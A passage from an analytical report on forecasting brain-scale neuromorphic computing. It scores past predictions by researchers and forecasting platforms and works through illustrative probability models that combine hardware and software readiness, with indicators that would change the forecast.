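They also estimated that a digital version would take 10 to 20 million chips. That is close to the 8 million or so Loihi 2 chips needed to hold 10¹⁵ synapses, though it looks far too high by neuron count, since 86,000 of these chips can hold 86 billion neurons. The agreement on synapses is partly luck, because their estimate was based on the arithmetic needed for neurons with detailed dendrites, while the Loihi 2 figure is based on memory.

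Hasler and Marr were right about the main obstacle. They thought it would probably be harder to find out which of the brain's computations are useful than to build the machine.

### Dates for ability

In a 2015 essay, Eliasmith expected projects then under way to run millions or billions of neurons in real time within three to four years, or by about 2019. He also predicted human-level intelligence and physical ability in about fifty years. For the years between, he assumed that the technology would double every 18 months, or increase about tenfold every five years.

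The hardware forecast was about half right. SpiNNaker, the basis for the forecast of "billions" of neurons, had capacity for a billion by 2019, and *Beyond LIF Neurons on Neuromorphic Hardware* describes its million processor cores as in use for research. But no reported run had used even a quarter of that capacity. Only Darwin Monkey, in 2025, has a capacity that would count as "billions".

Growth since 2019 has been much slower than he assumed. Four doublings in six years would have turned SpiNNaker's billion neurons into 16 billion by 2025, seven times Darwin Monkey's capacity.

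At his growth rate, a billion neurons in 2019 would become 86 billion, or brain scale, by about 2029, some 35 years before his date for human-level ability. He therefore can't have expected human-level ability to arrive as soon as the neuron count was high enough. He called the need to solve "difficult algorithmic and integration problems" perhaps the most fragile part of his forecast.

The essay's section on dates, *A future timeline*, includes a table of five stages of ability. The first includes simple language understanding and slow, robust movement. In the third, a machine speaks literally, like a child of four or five, and learns new tasks with many steps. The last combines nuanced language, above-average IQ and human agility. AI has not followed this order. Language models on conventional chips reached nuanced language decades ahead of the schedule, while robots still don't move as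 well as people.

It is too early to score the fifty-year forecast as written, because it is for a machine with a body. Fifty years already looks too long for machines to match people in cognitive tasks. The forecast remains open for neuromorphic hardware. Eliasmith expected neuromorphic chips to become the standard way to run artificial minds because simulating them on ordinary computers would take too much power, but so far developers have paid for that power.

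The most recent roadmap comes from the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation that asks scientists what to expect in their fields. GESDA's *Unconventional Computing* sets out three horizons for neuromorphic computing:

- Within five years, hardware suited to spiking networks reaches commercial scale, mostly because deep learning needs more efficient chips. Its algorithms can steer small robots in research settings but still perform worse than deep learning.
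- Within ten years, or by the mid-2030s, machines carry out "brain-scale simulations of bio-inspired architectures", and neuromorphic computing becomes the main approach for robots and other AI with a body.
- Within 25 years, or by about 2050, experiments show memory and logic that work in recognisably mammalian ways but are "still primitive compared to the naturally evolved brain".

This puts at least 15 years between brain-scale simulation and even a primitive version of brain-like cognition. GESDA also expects AI in general to have moved to neuromorphic technology by 2050, so neuromorphic chips could apparently succeed commercially by then without achieving brain-like cognition.

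The ten-year horizon will be hard to score because it doesn't specify a number of neurons, a speed or a species. A slow simulation of a mouse brain might qualify. GESDA also doesn't explain how the scientists arrived at their dates. An earlier GESDA overview by Jung and colleagues described existing models of neurons and learning as too simplistic, and neither document explains what would fix them by 2050.

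### Surveys and forecasting questions

No survey or forecasting platform appears to have asked when neuromorphic hardware will match the human brain in size or ability. The closest question about the hardware is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Which of the following companies will announce a new neuromorphic chip* (2022), which asked whether each of four companies would announce a new neuromorphic chip or system by the end of June 2023. The 66 forecasters gave Intel a 19% chance, IBM 3%, and BrainChip and Qualcomm 2% each.

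Intel did announce one, a small system called Kapoho Point that uses Loihi 2 chips. The usual measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result. The forecasters scored 0.66 for Intel, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by guessing 50%. One question is little evidence, but it suggests that forecasters who aren't specialists may not follow this field closely. They also underestimated progress, which most builders overestimated.

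Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus are loosely related. Anthony, in *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability*, asked how much computing power human-level ability will require. In 2024 the median answer of 122 forecasters was 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, 160 times Carlsmith's central estimate. The middle half of the distribution ran from 6.8 × 10¹⁴ to 4.3 × 10¹⁹, a range of more than 60,000-fold. Barnett, in *Will photonic tensor cores be ubiquitous in machine learning by 2030*, asked about another unconventional kind of chip, which uses light to do neural network arithmetic. The 95 forecasters gave it a 13% chance. This suggests that people seldom expect new hardware to displace GPUs quickly, but the question concerns widespread use, which a single brain-scale machine doesn't require.

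### Which errors recur

| Forecast | Made | Due | Hardware so far | Cognition so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markram: complete human brain model | 2008 | 2018 | Missed | Missed |
| Kurzweil: simulated people from brain scans | 2005 | 2029 | Not due, scanning far behind | Not due, plausible by another method |
| Modha: brain scale at 100 times the brain's power | About 2013 | None | Unmet, by a factor of about 1,000 | No forecast |
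| Hasler and Marr: brain-sized analog machine | 2013 | None | Not attempted | No forecast |
| Eliasmith: billions of neurons in real time | 2015 | About 2019 | Capacity of 1 billion, largest run 235 million | No forecast |
| Eliasmith: human-level ability | 2015 | About 2065 | Growing more slowly than assumed | Not due, probably too late for AI in general |
| GESDA: brain-scale simulation | About 2026 | Mid-2030s | Not due | No forecast |
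| GESDA: primitive brain-like memory and logic | About 2026 | About 2050 | No forecast | Not due |

The clearest error is to treat hardware as the last obstacle, as Markram did in 2008 and Eliasmith partly did in 2015. Researchers have since built much larger machines, but not brain models with a wide range of abilities. Hinton, Hasler and Marr all saw the problem at the time, so this criticism doesn't rest only on hindsight.

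Forecasters have also treated announced machines as though they already worked. Eliasmith's "billions" came from a 2008 paper on SpiNNaker's design, but the machine did not reach a capacity of one billion neurons until 2019. Eliasmith also discussed chips from IBM and Qualcomm that, as he acknowledged, did not yet exist. IBM made its chip, but Qualcomm's seems never to have reached the market as a neuromorphic processor. IBM's 4,096-chip rack and DeepSouth's brain-scale run have yet to appear. Of these five announcements, two clearly led to working hardware. Five cases are too few for a reliable success rate, but they are a good reason to count a machine only after someone has run a network on it.

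Counting neurons but not synapses is also an error, though it explains less of why the forecasts failed. IBM's 16-chip system had about 1/5,400 of the brain's neurons but only 1/25,000 of its synapses, so the neuron count made the gap look nearly five times smaller. The simulation of 530 billion neurons had six times as many neurons as a brain, but fewer than 200 synapses per neuron. Eliasmith's table also measures hardware only in neurons. But IBM missed its formal goal even though that goal included synapses, and Markram's forecast failed even though his model was far more detailed than most.

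Forecasters have also made the well-documented mistake of predicting that digital chips will soon stop improving, as Mead did in 1990 and Hasler and Marr did in 2013. This mistake makes neuromorphic hardware look more urgent than it is, which leads forecasters to expect more investment than builders get.

Forecasters' hardware dates have tended to be too early, but Eliasmith's date for human-level ability was probably too late for AI in general, because he expected progress to come from models of the brain. Making every date later by the same number of years would improve the hardware forecasts but make Eliasmith's worse.

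### Forecasters who build the machines

Most of these forecasters had a stake in the result, though Kurzweil is the main exception. Markram ran Blue Brain and made his ten-year forecast as its first phase was ending and he was planning a much larger project. Modha led a chip project that, with its partners, had received about $53 million from the US defence research agency DARPA by 2013. Eliasmith co-founded Applied Brain Research, one of the start-ups he lists as a sign of progress, and shared a research grant with the chip designer Kwabena Boahen. Johannes Schemmel, one of the four scientists who chaired GESDA's work on the topic, heads the Heidelberg group that builds BrainScaleS. The company behind the superconducting forecast for 2035 is trying to sell the technology.

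Researchers' stake in a design can affect how they compare it with others, even when their numbers are correct. Hasler and Marr compare five chips and conclude that their own group's chip, from Georgia Tech, has the best synapse density. Its synapses take up 133 square micrometres each, more than the 108 on a chip from the European FACETS project. The Georgia Tech chip ranks first only after they divide synapse area by the square of the feature size, which corrects for its older manufacturing process. This is a fair way to compare designs, but it assumes that analog synapses will shrink as much as the process does, and the whole roadmap depends on that assumption.

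Builders also know things that outsiders don't. Hasler and Marr's warning about algorithms and Eliasmith's about integration have both held up well, and builders' measurements of finished chips are usually the best available. The dates they give for unfunded machines deserve much less weight, because a date can help them raise the money.

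## Combining the estimates into a probability for each date

A brain-scale machine needs software as well as hardware to do anything intelligent, so a forecaster with a date for each still has to combine them. *The Uncertain Future*, an online model, was an early attempt to do this. The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed it in 2008 and released it in December 2009. Users entered their own estimates for hardware and for knowledge of the brain, and the program calculated the probability of "neuromorphic AI" for each year from 2010 to 2070.

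### How The Uncertain Future worked

The developers thought that futurists relied too much on single scenarios. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) argues that even experts become too confident in a scenario that is easy to picture. The developers asked users for a range of values for each input instead of a single guess. Two people who disagreed about the date could then find which input caused the disagreement.

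Users answered six main questions:

1. How likely is it that human-level AI is possible at all on non-biological hardware?
2. When will Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power per dollar, level off?
3. How much computing power does it take to simulate a human brain?
4. How much money will the best-funded project have for computers?
5. When will people know enough about the brain to build neuromorphic AI?
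6. When will human-level AI of any other kind arrive?

*A5 Math*, a technical page on the model's website, gives the formula for neuromorphic AI:

P(built by year t) = P(possible) × P(enough hardware by t) × P(enough knowledge by t)

There is enough hardware once

computing power per dollar × dollars available ≥ computing power needed

The money and the computing power needed are unknown but don't change over time. Each has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that may be wrong by powers of ten. Dividing one by the other gives another lognormal, whose mean μ and spread σ are

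μ = μ(needed) − μ(money)  and  σ² = σ²(needed) + σ²(money)

Because the spreads add as squares, the most uncertain input has by far the largest effect. In one answer that users could load, the computing power needed was 10^19.3 operations a second, with a spread of three powers of ten. Suppose a GPU performs 10^15 operations a second and costs $30,000, and the budget is uncertain by half a power of ten. A project with about $1 million has an 18% chance of having enough hardware, and one with $500 million has a 49% chance. Those budgets are the lowest and highest suggestions in *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI*. In another answer that users could load, the requirement was 10^14.5, with a spread of one power of ten, which gives even the $1 million project a 96% chance.

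The requirement is still the weakest input. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations a second.

The formula needs two changes before it can estimate when a neuromorphic machine will be built. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* uses "neuromorphic AI" to mean a software model of the human brain, which could run on any computer, so a forecaster should count only neuromorphic hardware. The hardware test also counts only operations, but today's neuromorphic machines are limited by memory rather than speed, so the forecaster should compare memory per dollar with the memory needed.

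### Checking the preset dates

For the questions about dates, the model used a lognormal distribution of the number of years after 1950, roughly when serious AI research began. Users could load presets based on published opinions, each with a mean and a spread but no units. The means must be base-10 logarithms. In base 10, Markram's mean of 1.832 corresponds to 67.9 years and gives 2018, the date that the developers took from his forecast. Kurzweil's mean of 1.8976 corresponds to 79 years and gives 2029, which also matches. Natural logarithms would put both dates in the 1950s.

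| Preset for knowledge of the brain | Mean | Spread | Middle date | Range of one spread either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markram | 1.832 | 0.08 | 2018 | 2006–2032 |
| Kurzweil | 1.8976 | 0.04 | 2029 | 2022–2037 |
| IBM's simulation of half a mouse brain | 1.903 | 0.04 | 2030 | 2023–2038 |
| Steven Rose, a sceptical neurobiologist | 2.5 | 0.08 | 2266 | 2213–2330 |

Markram's curve puts over a fifth of the probability before 2009, although everyone using the model knew that nobody had the necessary knowledge by then. The Rose preset gives a date even though Rose doubted that a computer could ever hold the brain's software. A lognormal curve eventually reaches 100%, so a forecaster who thinks something may never happen has to include that chance separately.

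The presets also show how to update a forecast when the predicted event hasn't happened. Markram's curve gave a 73% chance of enough knowledge by 2026. Deleting the years that have passed and rescaling the rest moves the middle date to 2033, but this update is too small, because the lack of success is also evidence against the whole curve. Suppose that in 2008 someone gave equal weight to Markram's curve and Rose's. Markram's gave a 27% chance of no success by 2026, and Rose's gave almost 100%. That person should now give Markram's curve a weight of 0.27 / (0.27 + 1), or about 21%.

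### Multiplying hardware by software

Let H(t) be the probability that the hardware is ready by year t, and S(t) the same for the software. Both are ready only when the later one arrives. If the two dates are independent, the probability is

P(both by t) = H(t) × S(t)

If two components each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2040, and the chances are independent, there is a 25% chance that both will be ready by then. The median date for having both is therefore later than the median date for either one.

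Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, applied the same idea to copying a brain into software. The program generated 100,000 random histories, each with dates for sufficient computing power, brain scanning and neuroscience, and took the latest of the three as the date of success. Half of the successful histories reached that point by 2064. Hardware arrived last in 56% of them and neuroscience in 35%.

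In a fifth of the histories, computers stopped improving too soon for the technology to succeed. Including these histories reduces the chance of success by 2064 from 50% to about 40%. When Sandberg used an older dataset on computing costs, 51% of the histories failed for this reason, and neuroscience replaced hardware as the most common bottleneck among those that succeeded. Sandberg warns that the results mostly combine his own guesses.

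For neuromorphic hardware, much of the uncertainty is about whether memory becomes far denser. It is easier to estimate the hardware's chances separately with and without that gain. If g is the probability of the gain, a the probability that the hardware is ready if it happens, and b the probability if it doesn't,

H = g × a + (1 − g) × b

If the date is 2040, the gain could mean DRAM with at least 2.1 gigabits per square millimetre in volume production by 2036, enough to fit 375 terabytes on 20 wafers. The hardware is ready when a neuromorphic machine runs 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses in real time, with each neuron modelled in as much detail as the software needs. The software is ready when someone has a network and learning method that could give such a machine a human range of cognitive abilities.

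The following inputs are illustrative. If the gain has a 0.3 chance, and the hardware has a 0.7 chance with it and 0.2 without it, then

H = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35

If the software has a 0.6 chance of being ready by 2040, the probability that both are ready by then is 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21. Raising the chance of the gain to 0.6 raises H from 0.35 to 0.50 and the result to 0.30.

Calculating a probability for other dates requires a curve for each input. This table uses lognormal curves like those in The Uncertain Future but starts them in 2026, so none of the probability falls in the past. Each curve passes through its illustrative value for 2040 and has a spread of 0.3, so the wait could easily be half or twice as long as the middle estimate.

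| By the end of | Hardware, with the gain | Hardware, without it | Software | Both, if the gain has a 0.3 chance | Both, if it has a 0.6 chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 2040 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 2050 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 2060 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The figures in the later rows are probably too high because the curves exclude the possibility that the hardware is never built. If there is a 20% chance that nobody ever builds it, regardless of how memory develops, and the curves describe only the other 80%, the probability for 2060 falls from 0.71 to 0.57.

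### When fabrication matters more than software

The product can't be higher than either of its factors. If the software has only a 0.1 chance, better chips can't raise the result above 0.1.

| Chance of software by 2040 | Both, with the original inputs | Both, if the density gain is certain | Both, if the software is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
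| 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

In the top row, the forecast depends mostly on software, and news about memory barely changes it. In the bottom row, almost all the remaining uncertainty is about hardware. The original example lies between them, since adding 0.1 to the chance of the density gain raises the result by 0.03 and adding 0.1 to the chance of software raises it by 0.035.

The effect of fabrication also depends on the difference between a and b. The example uses 0.7 and 0.2, a difference that may be too large. Forty-eight short stacks could hold a brain using memory that factories already make, so denser memory would mainly make the machine smaller, cheaper and more attractive to a buyer. If the hardware had a 0.5 chance without the gain instead of 0.2, doubling the chance of the gain would raise the final result only from 0.34 to 0.37. The original difference is easier to defend for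 compact brain scale, which needs the tall stack.

Dividing the forecast into many more steps can make it less reliable. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used many steps to forecast AI that can do nearly all valuable work as cheaply as people. Its estimates for the individual steps ranged from 16% to 95% and multiplied to 0.4%. The multiplication is valid as long as each estimate assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, but this is hard to do well. Someone who imagines that several hard steps have already succeeded should usually become more optimistic about the next one, and people often adjust too little. Small errors also build up. With ten steps, lowering each estimate from 80% to 70% reduces the result from 11% to 3%.

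A long chain of steps can also include one that isn't necessary. For example, a forecaster who required a 144-layer stack for every brain-scale machine would give far too low a probability. Both hardware and software are necessary, so a forecast based on these two factors has less room for such mistakes.

The Uncertain Future suggests also estimating the overall probability directly and comparing it with the product. If the two differ a lot, at least one is wrong.

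### Whether hardware and software are independent

The same developers admitted that independence was a simplification. The more detail a working brain model needs, the more hardware and knowledge it would require.

Here is how much this could matter, with hardware and software treated as independent within each case:

| Case | Chance of the case | Hardware by 2040 | Software by 2040 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
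| Simple neurons are enough | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Neurons need fine detail | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Average | – | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.285 |

The averages are the same as in the original example, but the chance of having both has risen from 0.21 to 0.285. A shared cause raises both the chance that the two succeed together and the chance that they fail together.

Conventional AI could be another shared cause, because it could help design chips, simulate heat in a stack, and trace neurons in brain images. It would probably help more with software than with fabrication, because engineers can test a learning rule on a computer but have to build real stacks to measure how often bonding fails.

 

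The cost of conventional AI also gives governments a reason to fund alternatives. ARIA, a British public research agency, is funding brain-inspired computing because it wants to make AI hardware much cheaper to build and run.

But successful AI on conventional chips could also remove the reason to build a brain-scale machine. A developer whose software already works on GPUs doesn't need 86 billion artificial neurons. Much of the possible energy saving from neuromorphic hardware comes from moving less data, and Uptime Institute (2025) notes that builders of the largest conventional AI clusters also put much of their effort into reducing data movement. Some neuromorphic researchers are aiming for small machines anyway. Garrett Kenyon of Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, talks about a mosquito-sized drone as smart as a mosquito.

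Suppose the hardware has a 0.25 chance if the software is ready, because the software already runs well elsewhere, and a 0.5 chance if it isn't. The overall chance of hardware is still 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35, but the chance of having both falls to 0.15. Dependence could therefore move the original 0.21 to anywhere between about 0.15 and 0.29 without changing either of the separate estimates. The safest formula is

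P(both) = P(software) × P(hardware, given the software)

because it makes the forecaster ask who would still pay for the machine once the software exists.

The software date could also depend on the hardware date. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, describe an argument from several AI researchers that once computing power beyond the brain's is cheap, someone will probably write human-level software within two decades. GPUs meet that condition as well as neuromorphic chips do, so the argument gives little reason to expect brain-scale neuromorphic hardware to bring the software sooner. The spare capacity on SpiNNaker and Hala Point has not yet led to human-level software.

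### Adding other routes to human-level ability

*A6 Math* combines neuromorphic AI, with probability N, and every other kind of AI, with probability C, as

P(either) = N + C − N × C

Subtracting the last term avoids double-counting the cases where both arrive. The formula is correct if the two are independent, but it gives a probability for AI in general. If other AI has a 0.95 chance and neuromorphic AI has a 0.21 chance, the combined probability is 0.96, so neuromorphic AI adds only one percentage point.

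The Uncertain Future also stopped its simulated history when human-level AI of any kind arrived, because the developers expected such AI to transform the world. Users had to estimate progress in neuroscience assuming that no such AI had arrived yet. Stopping there makes sense for dating the first human-level AI, but a forecast for human-level neuromorphic systems has to continue past that point because they could come years after a conventional one.

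The same formula is more useful for combining two routes to a human-level neuromorphic system. One is the brain-scale machine, which has a probability of 0.21 in the example. The other is to move conventional AI software onto a much smaller neuromorphic machine. If the second route has a 0.3 chance of succeeding by 2040, also an illustrative figure, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.21 + 0.3 − 0.063, or about 0.45. The routes aren't independent, since both need someone to keep making neuromorphic chips. Depending on how much they overlap, the total could be from 0.30 to 0.51.

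### Signs that should change the forecast

A useful indicator is an event that would change the forecast a lot and has a reasonable chance of happening. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to find such indicators for the risk of human extinction from AI. They interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters and wrote 75 questions about possible warning events. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the new questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting sites. The sample was small, but the same method can be used for neuromorphic hardware, which nobody has done yet.

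For example, suppose DRAM makers have a 0.8 chance of reaching 1.2 gigabits per square millimetre in volume production by the end of 2032 if the large density gain is coming, and a 0.2 chance if it isn't. Reaching that density would multiply the odds of the gain by four, from 0.3 / 0.7 to 1.2 / 0.7, raising its probability from 0.3 to 0.63. The chance of having both hardware and software by 2040 would then rise from 0.21 to 0.31. If DRAM makers miss the deadline, it falls to 0.15 instead. Averaged over the two outcomes, the forecast moves by nearly 8 percentage points.

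The memory figures deserve more attention than the possibility of a commercial wafer with a million working superconducting neurons. Such a wafer would change the forecast more, perhaps raising it to 0.5, but if it has only a 3% chance of appearing, the average change is less than 2 percentage points.

The thresholds below are judgements based on where the technology stands in 2026.

| What to watch | Raises the forecast | Lowers the forecast |
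|---|---|---|
| DRAM density in volume production | At least 1.2 Gb/mm² by the end of 2032 | Still below 0.9 Gb/mm² at the end of 2032 |
| Wafer stacking | 30 layers, with a published success rate of at least 99.5% per layer, by 2035; mainly affects compact brain scale | No working stack above 16 layers by 2035 |
| Largest network run on neuromorphic hardware | 10 billion neurons and 10 trillion separately stored synapses, in real time, by 2032 | Still below 1 billion neurons at the end of 2032 |
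| Energy to run a useful language model | At least 10 times less than a current GPU, at equal accuracy and precision, by 2030 | Less than 2 times less in every such test by 2030 |
| Funding | At least $500 million committed to one neuromorphic machine | Intel and one other large builder end their programmes |
| Models copied from brains | A model of a whole mouse brain predicts behaviour that its builders did not use to adjust it, by 2035 | No complete wiring map of a mouse brain by 2040 |
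| Learning throughout life | A neuromorphic system does it better than any GPU system by 2032 | A GPU system learns for a year and loses under 1% of its earlier test scores |

Only a documented run, not an announcement, counts towards the third row. The last row concerns the motive for building neuromorphic hardware, so success on GPUs would raise S but lower H.

Several of these signs may have the same cause. A large grant could pay for a bigger machine, a taller stack and a record network run, and a forecaster who multiplied the odds for each one would count the same evidence three times. It is better to update on the grant first and then ask how surprising those results are, given the grant.

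Software advances may also come with less warning than hardware advances. Sandberg expects models of smaller animal brains to appear well before a human one if computing power is the bottleneck, but thinks a breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly after years of little visible progress. A few years without visible progress should therefore lower the estimate for hardware more than the one for software.
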